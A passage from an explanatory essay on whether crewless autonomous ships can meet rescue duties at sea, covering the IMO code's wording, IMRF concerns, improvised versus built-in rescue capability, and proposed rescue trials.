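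The value of a relayed alert depends on which of the two duties applies. If a ship comes across a drifting boat that nobody has reported, telling the rescue services may save everyone in it. If the rescue services have asked the ship to help, they already know about the emergency and need a ship that can pick people up, so relaying the alert adds almost nothing. Waiting nearby is more useful, but only if a helicopter can get there. A large ship can shelter a small boat from the wind and light up the water for the helicopter.

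A defender of the lower standard might propose that owners of crewless ships pay for rescue aircraft instead of fitting every ship with a cradle and an emergency room. Near a coast, this could well save more lives for the same money. It would help much less in mid-ocean, where aircraft may be too far away to lift anyone from the water.

The final code favours Halog's side without settling the matter. It asks for a plan that lets the master help people "when obligated to do so", so a government that thinks a crewless ship has little obligation can still approve a minimal plan. IMRF's *IMO* (2025), a report on the June session, had already raised the concern that some countries would treat crewless ships as unable to rescue people, or only partly able to. IMRF wanted the IMO to clarify the ships' status and the industry to develop remote-controlled or automatic recovery equipment.

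### Designed help and improvised help

Even a good plan provides only the help that someone thought of beforehand. A ship with emergency space for 12 people may meet a boat carrying 80. A crew could put the others in cabins and corridors, ration the food, rig an awning on deck and find a passenger who can translate. Crews improvised similarly in New York in 2001, when they turned dinner boats into treatment areas. On a crewless ship, the other 68 people would depend on which spaces and supplies the remote master could unlock.

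A minimum rescue capability built into a ship is available on every voyage. Merchant crews are small and often tired, and few sailors have pulled a stranger from the sea. A powered cradle might lift an unconscious person more safely than four frightened sailors with a net. The IMRF wants strict rules, but it also believes that well-equipped autonomous ships could significantly improve search and rescue. If owners also fitted such equipment to conventional ships, crews could use it and still improvise when it was not enough.

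The survivors would be the only people on board who could improvise. Some might be strong enough to pull others up the ladder or keep them warm, as neighbours help each other after an earthquake, but they would need to know where the blankets are and which doors to avoid. A remote master could tell them over a loudspeaker. An AI agent could do so in their own language and talk to several groups at once, which a single master could not. The agent would still need the survivors to do the physical work, and they might be too weak after hours in cold water.

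Trials could show how much of a crew's rescue work a crewless ship can do. An owner could put dummies in the water at night without telling the remote centre, then record how many the ship detects and how long it takes to reach them. Volunteers in survival suits could try climbing the ship's ladder in moderate waves, with a crewed rescue boat beside them, and weighted dummies could represent people who cannot climb. A conventional ship should do the same exercise for comparison, because its crew may also miss some dummies.

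The IMO plans to collect data on autonomous ships before it writes the mandatory code, and it was due to decide in December 2026 what to collect. Rescue drills would be an obvious choice. The results could come too late, because governments may adopt the mandatory code before the data collection is complete, according to *IMO MSC 111* (2026), a summary by DNV, a company that certifies ships. Ships can stay in service for decades, and including a recovery cradle and a shelter in a design is much cheaper than adding them to a finished hull.
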